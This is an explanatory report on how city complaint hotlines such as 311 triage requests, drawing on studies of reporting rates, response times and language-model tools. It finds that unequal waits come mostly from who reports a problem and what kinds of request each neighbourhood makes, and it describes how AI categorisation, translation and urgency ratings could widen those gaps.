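# Whose complaints get delayed when language models triage citizen petitions and hotline calls

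## How a complaint gets its place in the queue

City governments take complaints about potholes, noise, missed rubbish collections and unheated flats through hotlines, websites and apps. In the United States the usual number is 311, the non-emergency counterpart of 911. Nearly 400 US cities and towns have such a service, according to *Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2025). Chinese cities run a similar hotline, 12345. New York's 311 received 36.5 million contacts in 2025, 17 million of them phone calls (City of New York, 2026).

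Triage is the sorting of incoming requests by urgency when an office cannot handle them all at once. Undertriage rates a request as less urgent than it is, so it waits too long, while overtriage rates a request as more urgent than it is, which makes others wait. Differential responsiveness means a faster or better response to some groups than to others with the same need. A district that mostly reports graffiti will wait longer on average than one that mostly reports burst pipes, but that alone is not unfair, because their needs differ.

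Language models, programs trained on large amounts of text, can now do much of the clerical work between a resident's complaint and an inspector's visit. How much a mistake harms the resident depends on the step at which it happens.

### A flat without heating

When a tenant's heating fails, the city does nothing until somebody reports it. A tenant who does not know the number, speaks little English or fears the landlord may wait a week to report it. Statistics on response times leave out that week because the city starts counting when it receives the report. San José's 311 records show where residents report problems, which is not necessarily where all the problems are, according to Data-Smart City Solutions, a Harvard publication on city data. Language models can make reporting a little easier. Denver's chatbot Sunny, in use since 2024, answers in 72 languages, according to GovTech's *311's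 Culture Shift in City Communications Now Aided by AI*. But software that learns from old complaints will have few examples from buildings where people rarely complain.

The tenant then calls or fills in a form, and has to fit the problem to a category the city recognises. Tang (2026), in *AI to Amplify Civic Participation*, recounts calling New York's 311 with a question about a city identity card. The service had no category for it, so the representative could not open a case and could only forward the question as feedback, with a reply due in 14 business days. Tang's card arrived early anyway, but a tenant's broken boiler would still need someone to repair it.

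Software can make this step easier or harder. Atlanta's 311 chatbot, which Zhou and colleagues studied through 144 survey comments and 16 interviews, is an older design that matches keywords. One user with a sidewalk problem had to call it a street problem before the chatbot would open a case. The chatbot handled under 3% of the city's requests, so most residents never had this difficulty. New York's app now has an AI-enabled "Smart Search". In *The 311 app has AI now. It kinda sucks*, Donnelly (2026) reports typing in "sewer backup" and not getting the right answer. That is one search by one reporter, but a failed search can delay a complaint because people who cannot find the right form file the wrong one or give up.

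Speech recognition can turn the tenant's phone call into text, and machine translation can turn a message in another language into English. Every later step works from that text. The closest look at such a system in use comes from an emergency line rather than a complaint line. Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, describe a September 2025 visit to a 911 centre in Ohio that had begun to translate text messages automatically, in 55 advertised languages. An Arabic speaker and a Nepali speaker tried it with the kind of messages people really send. The system supported only Modern Standard Arabic, which people seldom use for texting, and had trouble with dialect words and spellings. It recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but most Nepali speakers in the area text in Latin letters, and the tester was not sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard. The dispatcher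 sees the original beside the translation but usually cannot read it, and the sender never sees the translation, so neither is well placed to catch a mistake.

The office that must act on a hotline complaint probably never hears the call. It receives a work order, the written record of the complaint, in which a language model can condense a five-minute conversation into three lines. If the summary keeps "heating fault" but omits the newborn in the flat or the four days without heat, the complaint looks like a routine repair, and staff who handle it later can't tell that anything is missing unless they go back to the recording.

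The work order needs a category. *AI Appeals Processor* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) describes how well software assigns one at a Russian government agency that sorts citizens' letters into complaints, applications and proposals. On 1,500 test letters, individual officials had chosen the right label 67% of the time. The model that the agency put into service, a small neural network and not a large language model, was right 78% of the time. Beskorovainyi then read 100 misclassified letters. In 42 of them the writer did two things at once, such as reporting a broken lift and asking for its repair. A tenant who writes "the heating is off, please send someone" does the same. The other 58 errors had to do with the manner of writing: 31 letters used formal bureaucratic phrasing with no clear sign of what the writer wanted, and 27 mixed a factual account with emotional or judging language.

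A wrong category often brings a wrong deadline, because many cities have service level agreements, which are promises to respond to each type of problem within a set time. If the cold flat is filed as a general repair, it gets the deadline for general repairs. A language model can also rate urgency directly. In a laboratory exercise for *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eleven models assign invented police calls to one of five priority levels. *Scaling the Queue* (2026) proposes software for New York's buildings department to handle complaints, including ones about heat and hot water. The software would escalate a complaint, batch it with others, defer it or call for an immediate inspection. A rating that is too low is the simplest form of undertriage, and it leaves the tenant waiting behind less urgent cases, including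 ones that arrive later.

Someone must also decide which agency gets the complaint. A heating complaint sent to the wrong agency may sit there until a clerk notices, then start again elsewhere. Introduction 800, a bill that came before the city council in March (NYC Council, 2026), would require an agency that lacks jurisdiction over a complaint to notify 311. 311 would then have to reopen the complaint, forward it to the right agency and tell the resident. The bill suggests that some complaints now stall at the wrong agency.

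A language model can text the tenant a time slot for the visit, but it cannot supply more inspectors. If the phone number or flat number in the work order is wrong, the inspector may be unable to get in, and the tenant loses another few days. The last step is closing the case. "Closed" can mean that the heat is back on, or that an agency could do nothing. Introduction 852, which came before the NYC Council (2026) in April, would require 311 to state openly when an agency cannot resolve a request. A model that drafts closing notes from thin records could make the two outcomes even harder to tell apart. The tenant would then have to file a new complaint, while the city would count the first one as quickly resolved.

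### Where the delay becomes unequal

Unequal waits can come from unequal reporting, unequal reading of the same problem, or unequal action after triage. For example, two flats might lose their heat on the same night. The gap comes from reporting if one tenant calls in the morning and the other after a week. It comes from reading if both call at the same time about the same fault, but one complaint gets a lower urgency because of an accent, a misspelling or an address. It comes from action if both complaints get the same urgency, but inspectors reach one block days earlier.

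Unequal reporting and unequal reading need different evidence. A city's log of response times cannot show unequal reporting, because it contains nothing about the days before the call. It also cannot reliably show unequal reading, because a long wait looks consistent with a low urgency rating even when the rating was wrong. To find unequal reading, someone has to submit the same problem to the system twice in different words, or compare the assigned urgency with what the inspector found.

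Language models most directly affect how complaints are read. They also affect the other two steps, because a frustrating chatbot discourages people from reporting problems, and inspectors use a ranked list to decide where to go first. Even if a model read every complaint fairly, one neighbourhood could still stay cold for longer than others if its tenants called late or it had few inspectors.

### San José's "Other Issues"

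Some complaints wait because the form has no category for them. San José, California, lets residents choose from a short list of services, such as graffiti, potholes, illegal dumping and streetlights, or pick "Other Issues". As of May 2024 the list had no entry for a flat without heating, so a tenant reporting one would most likely have had to choose "Other Issues". Requests in a named category go straight to the right team, but those in "Other Issues" had to wait for a person to read them and decide where they belonged. Zhao (2024), in *Improving San José 311 Efficiency*, reports that 15 staff routed over 50,000 of these by hand each year. Between 2018 and 2020 they made up almost a third of all requests the city received.

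The city wanted to know what the requests filed under "Other Issues" were about. A team from Dell first used LDA, which treats each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words that tend to occur together. The city's analysts then used BERTopic, which uses an early language model to represent each request as a list of numbers and groups requests with similar meanings. Neither method assigns urgency or communicates with residents. In a pilot on about 10,300 requests, the most common subjects were homelessness and encampments, road and infrastructure problems, and illegal parking. Many requests belonged in an existing category, such as reports of abandoned vehicles, which had their own entry.

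Based on this, San José added service types and internal labels. Counting the new labels, the share of requests from 2018 to 2023 with no category fell from 30% (397,223 requests) to 6% (74,026). Much of that drop came from relabelling old requests, which did not speed up repairs. Zhao says that reporting times at the contact centre fell but gives no figures, and does not compare waiting times for "Other Issues" requests with those for potholes. Faster routing plausibly shortened the wait, but this was not measured.

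The category list also affected demand, because residents ask for services they see listed. From 2018 to 2020, requests for junk pickup averaged about 1% of the total, even counting those the software found under "Other Issues". In 2021 the city gave junk pickup its own category, and the share rose to about 24%.

The data cleaning is the step most relevant to unequal delay. Before training the larger model on requests from 2018 to 2021, the analysts removed requests of one word or less, which were 24% of the total, and requests not in English, which were another 3%. They prepared the 2022 and 2023 requests in a similar way, and about 17,000 of 149,417 ended up without a label. The analysts had ordinary technical reasons for this, since a single word gives a topic model little information, but residents who wrote least, or wrote in Spanish or Vietnamese, had the least influence on the new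 categories. According to Hoodline (2026), by June 2026 a city IT analyst had built another tool, which sorts the "Other Issues" field into recurring themes and saves hundreds of staff hours a year.

### What AI decides on US lines today

Police and emergency centres have been putting AI on their non-emergency numbers quickly. In April 2026, Colorado Springs police began testing an assistant from the company Axon to triage non-emergency calls, and they launched it in September (Smith, *CSPD launches AI agent on non-emergency calls*, 2026). Boulder chose an Axon agent called Ashley for the same job (Ankeney, *Colo. Police Department to Use AI Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls*, 2026). La Mesa, California, put a voice assistant on its line in July to cut waiting times (KGTV, *La Mesa Police launch AI assistant for non-emergency calls*, 2026). Staff shortages drive much of this. Guey and colleagues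 cite a survey of 774 US centres in which one in four dispatch positions had been vacant between 2019 and 2022.

Some of these systems make decisions, but the software behind complaint forms mostly advises. SeeClickFix, a 311 product that cities buy, can suggest a category from a resident's typed words or photo but never assigns one, and the feature stays off until a city turns it on, according to CivicPlus' *February 13, 2026 SeeClickFix 311 CRM Release Notes* (2026). New York's app matches photos to possible request types, according to City & State's *How NYC government is using AI* (2026). Kansas City planned in 2025 to go further and have AI categorise and route requests, according to Axios' *Kansas City will start using AI to improve 311 services* (2025).

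On the phone, the AI decides whether the caller reaches a person. Salt Lake County's emergency centre receives about 600,000 non-emergency calls a year, and about 70% of them are routine questions. It scheduled an AI agent to start on December 4, 2026, answering those questions and passing anyone who describes an emergency to a dispatcher. In KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*, the centre's director said the agent is "set very sensitive" to emergencies. Much still depends on how callers describe them. Someone who mentions a smell of gas in passing, or in a dialect the software handles badly, could get a text message with office hours instead of reaching a dispatcher.

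In Riverside, California, people who dial 311 press 1 for a city employee or 2 for an AI assistant called Rivy, which can submit a service request. They can switch to a person at any time. Rivy has taken 8,919 calls and city staff about 129,000, and roughly a quarter of Rivy's callers went on to a live operator, according to TechSpot's *A California city built a $50,000 AI for its 311 line* (2026). Because callers can switch, a misunderstanding delays them by a minute or two, less than it would if the AI were the only way to reach the city.

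Software that is only meant to advise can also end up deciding in practice. In the Russian agency, an official confirms every label before a letter moves. When officials there later checked a sample of live letters with the software's labels in front of them, they judged more than 95% of the labels correct. Beskorovainyi warns against comparing that figure with the 78% from the test, because the model had been retrained several times and the letters were different. Seeing the labels may also have raised the officials' figure, since people tend to accept a suggested answer.

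### The missing audit

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an audit that breaks down a working complaint-sorting system's errors or delays by neighbourhood, dialect or literacy. The closest is the Ohio visit, which did not measure priority or waiting time. The centre's staff had no evaluation data from their supplier, and Court and colleagues could not establish for certain what kind of model did the translating. Guey and colleagues call the fairness of language models in emergency triage and dispatch "largely untested". Evidence on who waits longer therefore has to come from hotlines run mainly by people and from laboratory tests on models.

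Beskorovainyi, who led development of the commercial product the Russian agency uses, writes that the evaluation did not test whether error rates differ between groups of citizens, regions or writing styles. Beskorovainyi adds that such differences could mean unequal delays, and that any agency deploying a system like this should monitor them.

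## New York 311: who reports a problem, and how soon

A neighbourhood that sends the city few complaints may have few problems, or many that nobody reports. The records look the same in both cases, because the number of complaints depends on both how often problems occur and how quickly residents report them once they exist (the reporting rate).

Counts also change when reporting gets easier. Boston launched a new 311 app in August 2015. Requests from Jamaica Plain, a young and well-educated neighbourhood, then rose by 234.5%, compared with 82.3% citywide, according to Data-Smart City Solutions' *When Residents and Algorithms See Different Problems*. This is probably because its residents adopted the app sooner, not because its streets deteriorated so much faster than the rest of the city's.

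The research on reporting rates does not test language models, but any software can sort only the complaints a city receives.

### Estimating the delay from duplicate reports

Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, estimate reporting rates from complaint records alone, using duplicate reports of the same problem. The first report of a fallen branch establishes that the branch is there. If three more people report it within two days, residents of that area report such things quickly. If nobody else reports it for a month, residents there report slowly, and the first report probably took a long time too.

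The method has four steps:

1. Group the reports by problem, so that five calls about one branch count as one problem with four duplicates.
2. Start a clock for each problem at its first report, the earliest moment at which the city knows that the problem exists.
3. Stop the clock when an inspector visits or the agency issues a work order. Liu and colleagues also stopped it after 100 days, because somebody outside the agency may have cleared the problem by then.
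4. Add up the duplicates and divide by the total number of days on all the clocks.

The result is the reporting rate, and one divided by that rate is the mean delay between the start of a problem and its first report. The delay can be calculated this way if reports arrive independently and at a steady average rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process. The average wait for the next report is then the same from any starting point, whether the branch has just fallen or somebody has just reported it.

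Liu and colleagues prove that their estimate of the reporting rate remains valid even though inspectors often come sooner when more people complain. This requires that the decision to end the observation period depend only on reports that have already arrived. Ending the period at the last report would break this rule by leaving out the later days without reports. In a simulation with a true rate of 2 reports a day, that mistake produced estimates of about 9.

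Suppose two areas each have 100 problems, and the city tracks each problem for 10 days after its first report, for a total of 1,000 days per area. The first area yields 200 duplicate reports, or 0.2 per problem per day, so the mean delay before the first report is 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 days. The second yields 50, or 0.05 per problem per day, so its mean delay is 20 days. Both areas have 100 problems in the city's records, but those in the second went unreported for 15 days longer on average.

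The same rates show why counts mislead. Suppose each problem disappears by itself after 10 days. The chance that nobody reports it in that time is e^(−0.2 × 10), about 14%, in the first area and e^(−0.05 × 10), about 61%, in the second. Out of 100 problems in each area, the city would hear of 86 in the first and 39 in the second. The second area would need about 220 problems to produce as many entries as the first does with 100.

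### Where the method breaks down

The estimates assume that reports are independent, which isn't true when one resident calls repeatedly about the same tree. New York's parks department gave Liu and colleagues anonymised caller details, so they could remove repeat calls with a matching name, phone number or email address. Some callers leave no details, but treating all of them as repeat callers changed the estimates very little.

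Reports also stop being independent when potential callers talk to each other, as neighbours may about bedbugs in their building. The method is therefore much better suited to potholes and fallen trees, which strangers come across separately, than to a flat without heating.

If neighbours clear a branch themselves and the method keeps counting the time afterwards as time without a report, their area looks slower to report than it is. The method also needs somebody to recognise duplicate reports. New York's parks department marked duplicates only for problems it inspected, which covered 63% of requests, so the results describe only those problems. Chicago marks duplicates whether or not anyone has inspected the problem.

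Liu and colleagues checked their estimates using Tropical Storm Isaias, which hit New York on August 4, 2020. The department received 15,266 requests that day, compared with about 200 on a usual day, so they knew roughly when those problems had begun. They sorted the problems into 30 groups by estimated delay and compared each group's average estimate with its average true delay. The correlation was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. For single problems it was only 0.20. The method is therefore good for comparing kinds of problem and places, but it can't reliably estimate when a particular tree fell.

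### Which neighbourhoods report faster

The New York data covered 223,416 requests about street trees from mid-2017 to mid-2020, of which inspectors had followed up about 140,000. Liu and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allowed for the type of problem, the size and condition of the tree and the inspector's risk score, so that they could compare similar problems in different places. These are the model's estimates of the mean delay before a first report:

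| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, highest risk score | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage to a tree | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Roots damaging a sewer or sidewalk | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

Residents of both boroughs reported dangerous problems much sooner than minor ones. Reporting speed differed more between smaller areas than between boroughs. Liu and colleagues compared census tracts, which have a few thousand residents each, and found that people in downtown Manhattan reported similar problems about three times as fast as people in Queens.

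Richer, whiter and better-educated tracts tended to report faster. Reporting rates were about 6% higher in tracts one standard deviation above average in their share of white residents, about 5% higher for the same difference in income, and about 4% higher for college degrees. Tracts with more Black residents reported about 4% more slowly. Population density made a larger difference, at 8%, presumably because more people walk past each tree in denser tracts. None of these differences alone is nearly large enough to explain a threefold gap.

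The link with education is also the weakest. When Liu and colleagues modeled education together with income, race, age and renting, tracts with more graduates reported slightly more slowly. Once they added density, education made no clear difference. Tracts with higher incomes and larger shares of white residents reported faster whether or not the model included density.

The size of the gap between Manhattan and Queens depends on a modelling choice. Most problems drew only one report, so Liu and colleagues assumed that some could never draw a second, for instance because an official had marked the spot as already reported. The model estimated that 66% of problems were of this kind. Manhattan's reporting rate is about double Queens's with this assumption, but only about 3% higher without it. The assumption makes the model fit the many single reports better, but both versions predict how many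 reports a given problem will draw about equally well. Some differences appear in both versions. Staten Island's reporting rate, for example, is nearly one and a half times Brooklyn's even without the assumption. The evidence that some places report faster than others is therefore stronger than the evidence for how the boroughs rank.

Liu and colleagues also analyzed 949,352 requests to Chicago's transportation and water departments. Reporting speeds again varied widely by area. As in New York, denser areas reported faster and areas with more Black residents reported more slowly, but some other social factors were related to reporting differently in the two cities.

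### Comparing complaints with actual conditions

Cities sometimes have independent records of problems, which show more directly whether a neighbourhood that complains little has fewer of them. In Kansas City, Missouri, inspectors had scored the surface of nearly 30,000 street segments from 0 to 100. In *Bias in smart city governance*, Kontokosta and Hong (2021) used these scores, street lengths and the number of adjacent properties to calculate how many street complaints each small area should have produced, then compared that with the actual number.

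The areas that complained less than expected had an average street score of 48, compared with 68 in those that complained more than expected. Part of that difference comes from the method, which predicts more complaints wherever streets are worse. But in a separate survey with 21,046 responses, residents of the under-reporting areas also rated street maintenance lower, at 2.15 out of 5 compared with 2.91 elsewhere, so they had noticed the bad streets and still complained less. Median income in the under-reporting areas was $35,626, less than half that in the over-reporting areas, and 55% of residents were Black, compared with 11%.

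Kontokosta and Hong then compared two ways the city could allocate about 1,665 pothole repairs. If it allocated them in proportion to complaints, the poorest quarter of neighbourhoods would get 413 and the richest quarter 401. If it went by street scores instead, the poorest quarter would get 543 and the richest 319. These are calculations, not a record of what the city did, but they estimate how many repairs the poorest neighbourhoods would lose if the city treated complaint volume as need.

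New York has enough inspections to test this for several kinds of problem. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) combines 9.6 million 311 reports with about a million inspection ratings of streets, parks, rat infestations, food businesses and consumer complaints. It excludes inspections prompted by complaints, since those would carry the same bias as the complaints. The model estimates each tract's true condition from inspections there and in neighbouring tracts, and separately estimates how likely residents are to report a given condition.

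Predictions from reports alone had a correlation of 0.10 with later inspection ratings, compared with 0.53 for predictions from both reports and inspections. Most of that improvement came from the inspections, because reports were a useful guide to conditions only for rats and were almost uninformative for the other four types of problem. Richer, denser, whiter and better-educated tracts reported more than other tracts with the same conditions.

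After a storm, no inspector may have seen the flooded streets. Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*, therefore inferred flooding from reports in neighbouring tracts. If residents of every surrounding tract report flooding, a tract with no reports probably flooded too. In their model of Hurricane Ida, which struck New York in 2021, each neighbouring tract that flooded rather than stayed dry multiplied a tract's own odds of flooding by about 1.8. Tracts that probably flooded but had no reports then show where reporting rates are low. Over three storms, the estimated reporting rate for white residents was on average 24% higher than for Black residents, 18% higher than for Hispanic residents and 12% higher than for Asian residents.

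This approach needs no inspections, but it has no record of actual flooding to check its results against. Flooding depends on drains and slopes as well as on what happened in neighboring areas, but the model leaves out drains and slopes.

All three New York studies found that people in whiter tracts report problems more readily. Liu and colleagues and Balachandar and colleagues also found more reporting where more people rent, while Agostini and colleagues found more where more people own their homes. Garg co-wrote all three studies, so their shared finding on race is less independent than if separate teams had reached it.

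Cameras could provide a check that covers every street. In Jamaica Plain, a vehicle with cameras and laser sensors recorded 4,856 pavement defects. According to Data-Smart City Solutions, only 79 of 1,000 sampled 311 reports were within 50 metres of one. The reports covered 14 years and the scan was a snapshot, so the city could have filled many of the potholes long before the vehicle passed. Nearly two thirds of the defects were cracks, which residents seldom report. The low overlap therefore does not show that residents were wrong or that they had missed most of the serious damage. A comparison within one neighbourhood also cannot show which neighbourhoods under-report.

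### Heat and hot water: two conflicting answers

Heating and hot water are the largest category of complaint to New York's 311, and the evidence on who doesn't report these problems is contradictory. Kontokosta, Hong and Korsberg (2017), in *Equity in 311 Reporting*, trained a model on building records to predict which apartment buildings would have heating violations in the winter of 2016–17. In 19,317 buildings, about 14% of the total, the model predicted a violation but nobody had complained. Compared with buildings where tenants complained although the model predicted no violation, these buildings were in areas with lower rents and incomes, more minority residents and more people with limited English.

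This design is partly circular because New York's housing inspectors mostly visit after a complaint. A building whose tenants never call therefore seldom receives a violation, and a model that learns from violations may rate it as sound.

*Estimating Reporting Bias in 311 Complaint Data* (Boxer, Hong, Kontokosta and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.6 million heating and hot water complaints from 2010 to 2018 without using violations. Its model estimates the chance of a heating failure from the building's age, structure and boiler, and the chance that a household calls from the make-up of the neighbourhood. It also allows for building size. If each household calls with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *u* households calls is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*u*. With *p* at 5%, that chance is only 14% in a building with three flats but 87% in one with 40. Heating failures in small buildings can therefore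 easily go unreported even when tenants are as willing to call as anyone else.

The results partly reversed those of 2017. Silence was more common in areas with higher rents and more elderly people, children and Asian-language speakers with limited English. It was less common in areas with more Black residents or more Spanish speakers with limited English. For buildings that had complained at least once, Boxer and colleagues also compared calls per flat per day with those from buildings of similar size and outage length. They describe the two measures' results as highly consistent.

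The newer study is stronger, but it makes its own assumption, that building records capture the causes of heating failures. If landlords in poor areas neglect boilers in ways those records miss, the model will count the calls from extra breakdowns as greater willingness to call. It is also possible that people in poorer areas do report cold flats readily and potholes rarely. In Kansas City, poorer areas complained less about streets but more about the condition of properties. If a city applied the same neighbourhood correction to every type of complaint, it could make some of its errors worse.

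### When repetition counts as urgency

New York's parks department decides which trees to inspect partly by how many reports each problem has and how early the first one came, according to Liu and colleagues. Both criteria favour areas that report quickly. If a branch falls on the same day in each of the two areas of the worked example, and officials treat both areas the same by sending someone after the third report, that report arrives after 15 days on average in the first area and 60 days in the second. The gap between the areas is therefore 45 days, compared with 15 days for the first report.

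New Yorkers reported hazards about 3.3 times as fast as illegal tree damage, so within one area, a problem with many reports is often more serious than one with few. But comparing raw report counts between areas leads to errors. In Kansas City, about 19% of pothole complaints in over-reporting areas were duplicates or concerned something outside the city's responsibility, compared with less than 4% in under-reporting areas.

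A language model could pick up this bias in several ways. The city might give it the number of complaints directly. *Scaling the Queue*, the proposal for New York's buildings department, includes complaint recurrence and neighbourhood complaint frequency among its system's inputs. A work order might show that this is the fifth call about the same leak. Or the model might learn from old priority decisions by staff who moved repeated complaints up the list. If it also groups duplicates and fails to match a Spanish report with an English one about the same leak, the count will be too low where residents speak several languages. The first three effects could occur even if the model read every complaint without prejudice, but none of these studies measured any of the four in a language model.

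Ordinary accuracy tests could miss the problem. When Balachandar and colleagues trained a model on reports alone, it predicted future reports much better than their combined model did (a correlation of 0.54 against 0.24) but was far worse at predicting what inspectors would find. In Agostini and colleagues' study of floods, a version of the model that assumed equal reporting rates everywhere predicted later flood reports as well as the version that let rates differ. But when they used each version to choose 100 tracts with no reports for inspection, the equal-rates version gave non-white residents and those without a high school degree a smaller share of the visits. A city that judged its software by how well it predicted the next month's complaints would have no reason to prefer the fairer version, and might choose a model that is worse at predicting actual conditions.

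One remedy is to compare each area's complaints with its usual level. Kontokosta and colleagues suggested in 2017 that a burst of complaints from an under-reporting neighbourhood may signal a more pressing problem than the same number from elsewhere. When Kontokosta and Hong weighted pothole complaints this way, the poorest quarter's share rose from 413 repairs to 626. It would get 543 based on street scores alone, so the correction may overshoot.

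Another remedy is to rank problems by when they probably began. Under the estimates for high-risk trees, a hazard first reported in Queens on Tuesday probably started before one first reported in Manhattan on Monday, so it would go first. The storm data suggest that such estimates will often be wrong for individual trees, though they should shorten the gap on average. Neither remedy helps with problems that nobody reports. For those, Liu and colleagues propose sending inspectors to areas with low reporting rates, and they write that the parks department was considering it.

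## Thirteen US cities: who waits after reporting

City records show how long a request stayed open after a resident reported a problem. *Unequal Responsiveness in City Service Delivery* (Hamel and Holliday, 2024) compares these waits for about 42 million 311 requests in 13 large cities, including New York, Los Angeles, Houston and Philadelphia. The requests date from 2011 to 2019, before language models were sorting complaints, so the results describe city staff and their procedures.

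Hamel and Holliday found no evidence that cities responded faster to whiter or richer neighbourhoods when the requests were of the same type. Across all requests, however, those neighbourhoods got faster responses on average. Both findings can hold because different neighbourhoods make different types of requests.

### How equal treatment produces unequal waits

Suppose a city takes 2 days to handle a pothole request and 20 days to handle a housing repair request, whichever area it comes from. In one area, 80% of requests are for potholes and the rest are for housing repairs, so the average wait is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.6 days. In another area, only 40% are for potholes, so the average is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 20 = 12.8 days. Residents of the second area wait more than twice as long on average, although the city handles each type of request equally fast in both areas.

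With only two types of request, the gap is the difference in the areas' shares of requests for the slow service multiplied by the difference in waiting times, or 0.4 × 18 = 7.2 days. It grows if the areas' mixes of requests become less alike or if the difference in waiting times widens.

To see how much of the real gap arises this way, Hamel and Holliday sorted small census areas into top, middle and bottom groups by share of white residents, and separately by income per person. They compared waits among all requests in the same city and month, then among only those requests that were for the same service.

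Two potholes can differ in urgency, so some versions of the analysis also adjusted for an area's distance from the city centre, population density and walkability, as rough signs of need. These factors made little difference among requests of the same type. An area twice as far from the centre waited about 0.6% longer.

Six of the cities also had data on expected waits, which appear to be the city's own targets. The table gives the estimates with the controls for need, converted to percentages:

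| Comparison | All requests | Same type of request |
|---|---|---|
| Actual wait, least white areas against whitest | 5.3% longer | 0.4% longer |
| Actual wait, poorest areas against richest | 2.5% longer | 0.1% shorter |
| Expected wait, least white areas against whitest | 23% longer | 0.2% shorter |
| Expected wait, poorest areas against richest | 23% longer | under 0.1% shorter |

The 2.5% gap by income is statistically borderline. For the same type of request, the differences are too small for residents to notice, since 0.4% of a ten-day wait is about an hour.

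The overall gap is larger in some versions of the analysis. In one version, which covers the ten most common services in each city, the least white areas waited 18% longer than the whitest, and the poorest areas waited 12% longer than the richest. Among requests of the same type, the gaps stayed below 1%.

Hamel and Holliday also split the areas into tenths by income and found a small exception. For the same type of request, the richest tenth got slightly faster service than most others. But the areas that waited longest, 3.7% longer by comparison, were also above the middle in income, and the poorest tenth showed no clear difference.

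Gaps in opposite directions can cancel out, leaving an average near zero. Governing magazine reported that in an earlier, seven-city version of the research, Los Angeles removed graffiti faster in wealthy neighbourhoods but dealt with dead animals and broken streetlights faster in less affluent ones. Even when response times are the same, service can be unequal if the problems are worse in one place, as with the streets in Kansas City's under-reporting areas. The controls for need would account for such a difference only roughly.

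### Testing for deliberate neglect

Hamel and Holliday found no evidence that cities are slow at certain services because of who asks for them. They compared each service in each city with itself over time to see whether waits grew when more of its requests came from poor or non-white areas. A service's average wait was not linked to the previous month's difference in demand between non-white and white areas, or between poor and rich ones. Yearly figures gave the same result.

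This test can miss neglect that never changes. If a city has understaffed its housing inspections for decades because the people who need them are poor, waits will be long every month, whatever the demand. Hamel and Holliday therefore also compared the same service across cities to see whether it was slower in cities where poor or non-white areas requested it more. Again they found no link, though these estimates were less precise. They cautiously conclude that the overall gap may not reflect deliberate bias, and that poorer and less white areas tend to ask for services that need more time and resources.

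### Is slower service for poorer areas' problems unfair?

Some jobs do take more work. A crew can fill a pothole in one visit, but a housing complaint may require an inspector to get into the flat, a notice to the landlord, time for the landlord to act and a second visit. Aiming for equal average waits would make little sense, since a city could achieve them by filling potholes more slowly. An older study of San Antonio also supports this view. Looking back on it, Lineberry (1988) wrote that class, race and political power did not correlate well with who got better services, and that officials' working rules and the character of the neighbourhood mattered more.

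The opposing view is that a city partly chooses how long a service takes, because it decides how many inspectors to hire and what deadlines to set. Working rules can unintentionally disadvantage poor areas. A city might set a distant deadline because the job is hard or because it gives the job low priority, so the long expected waits in the table fit both views.

In New York, how long residents wait can depend heavily on housing problems. *Why Do Some New Yorkers Wait Longer for City Services?*, an online analysis of 3.2 million closed complaints from 2024, gives a median wait of 10.8 hours in the poorest quarter of neighbourhoods and 3.9 hours in the richest. It estimates that 97.8% of this gap would disappear if the poorest quarter kept its own response speed for each type of complaint but had the richest quarter's mix of complaints. Repairs inside homes and health hazards, such as missing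 heat or rats, made up 31.4% of complaints in the poorest quarter and 9.6% in the richest.

The analysis traces this difference to landlords. Tenants are supposed to ask the landlord first and call 311 only if that fails. Owner-occupiers with a leak call a plumber, and responsive landlords fix leaks before tenants complain to the city. Tenants whose landlords put off repairs have to rely on the city, whose process for making landlords act is slow.

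Whether the extra wait is unfair depends largely on what happens during it. If a repair takes 20 days because the law gives the landlord 15 days to act, hiring inspectors would change little. But if the complaint spends those 15 days waiting for an inspector, the city could shorten the wait by moving staff from less harmful problems. None of these analyses separates the two kinds of delay. Hamel and Holliday's results are good evidence against the charge that cities do the same job more slowly in poor areas, but they are much weaker evidence on whether cities give enough staff to the jobs that poor areas need.

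### How a fair-looking model could widen the gap

A language model that sets urgency could widen the gap in waits between areas even if it treats all complaints of the same type alike. Suppose it learns from old records in which the city fixed potholes quickly and housing problems slowly, and it takes speed as a sign of urgency. It rates potholes as more urgent, so the city moves staff from housing repairs to potholes. Potholes now take 1 day and housing repairs take 22. In the earlier example, the average wait falls from 5.6 to 5.2 days in the first area and rises from 12.8 to 13.6 days in the second, so the gap grows from 7.2 to 8.4 days.

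An auditor who changed only the address in a housing complaint would find no bias in this model, because the rating would stay the same. To find the problem, the auditor would have to compare how the model rates each type of complaint with how much harm that type causes. This example is a calculation, not a result from a working system, but it assumes only that the model copies a city's existing priorities.

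The category can have an even larger effect. According to the Dallas City Auditor's *Audit of Communications & Customer Experience/311 Service Level Agreements* (2026), the city allows one calendar day for a hazardous pothole, three business days for a routine pothole and 60 business days for a routine street repair. A model might file "dangerous pothole" correctly but put "the road outside is all broken up" under street repair, even if both residents are describing the same kind of hole. If people in one neighbourhood tend to use the vaguer wording, they will wait far longer.

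A comparison like Hamel and Holliday's would not detect this, because it takes the recorded category as given. Within each category, such as "street repair" or "pothole", everyone would wait equally long.

Broad categories can create the opposite error, making a difference in the types of complaints look like unequal treatment of the same problem. In the New York analysis, "infrastructure" complaints took an average of 163 hours in the poorest quarter and 66 in the richest. Repairs inside homes, which are much slower than street repairs, made up about 68% of those complaints in the poorest quarter and only 28% in the richest.

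### Philadelphia's 54% gap

A more recent analysis of Philadelphia seems to contradict Hamel and Holliday. In *18 Days in 19142. Four Days in 19103*, Nick Jain, a businessman and blogger, examined roughly 466,000 requests from 2024 and 2025. The median lower-income ZIP code waited roughly 54% longer than the median higher-income one. ZIP code 19142 is Elmwood, and 19103 is part of Center City.

The 54% figure does not control for the type of request. In the pothole example, the second area waited 129% longer than the first with no difference in treatment. A gap of 54% therefore does not by itself show that the city treats poor areas worse.

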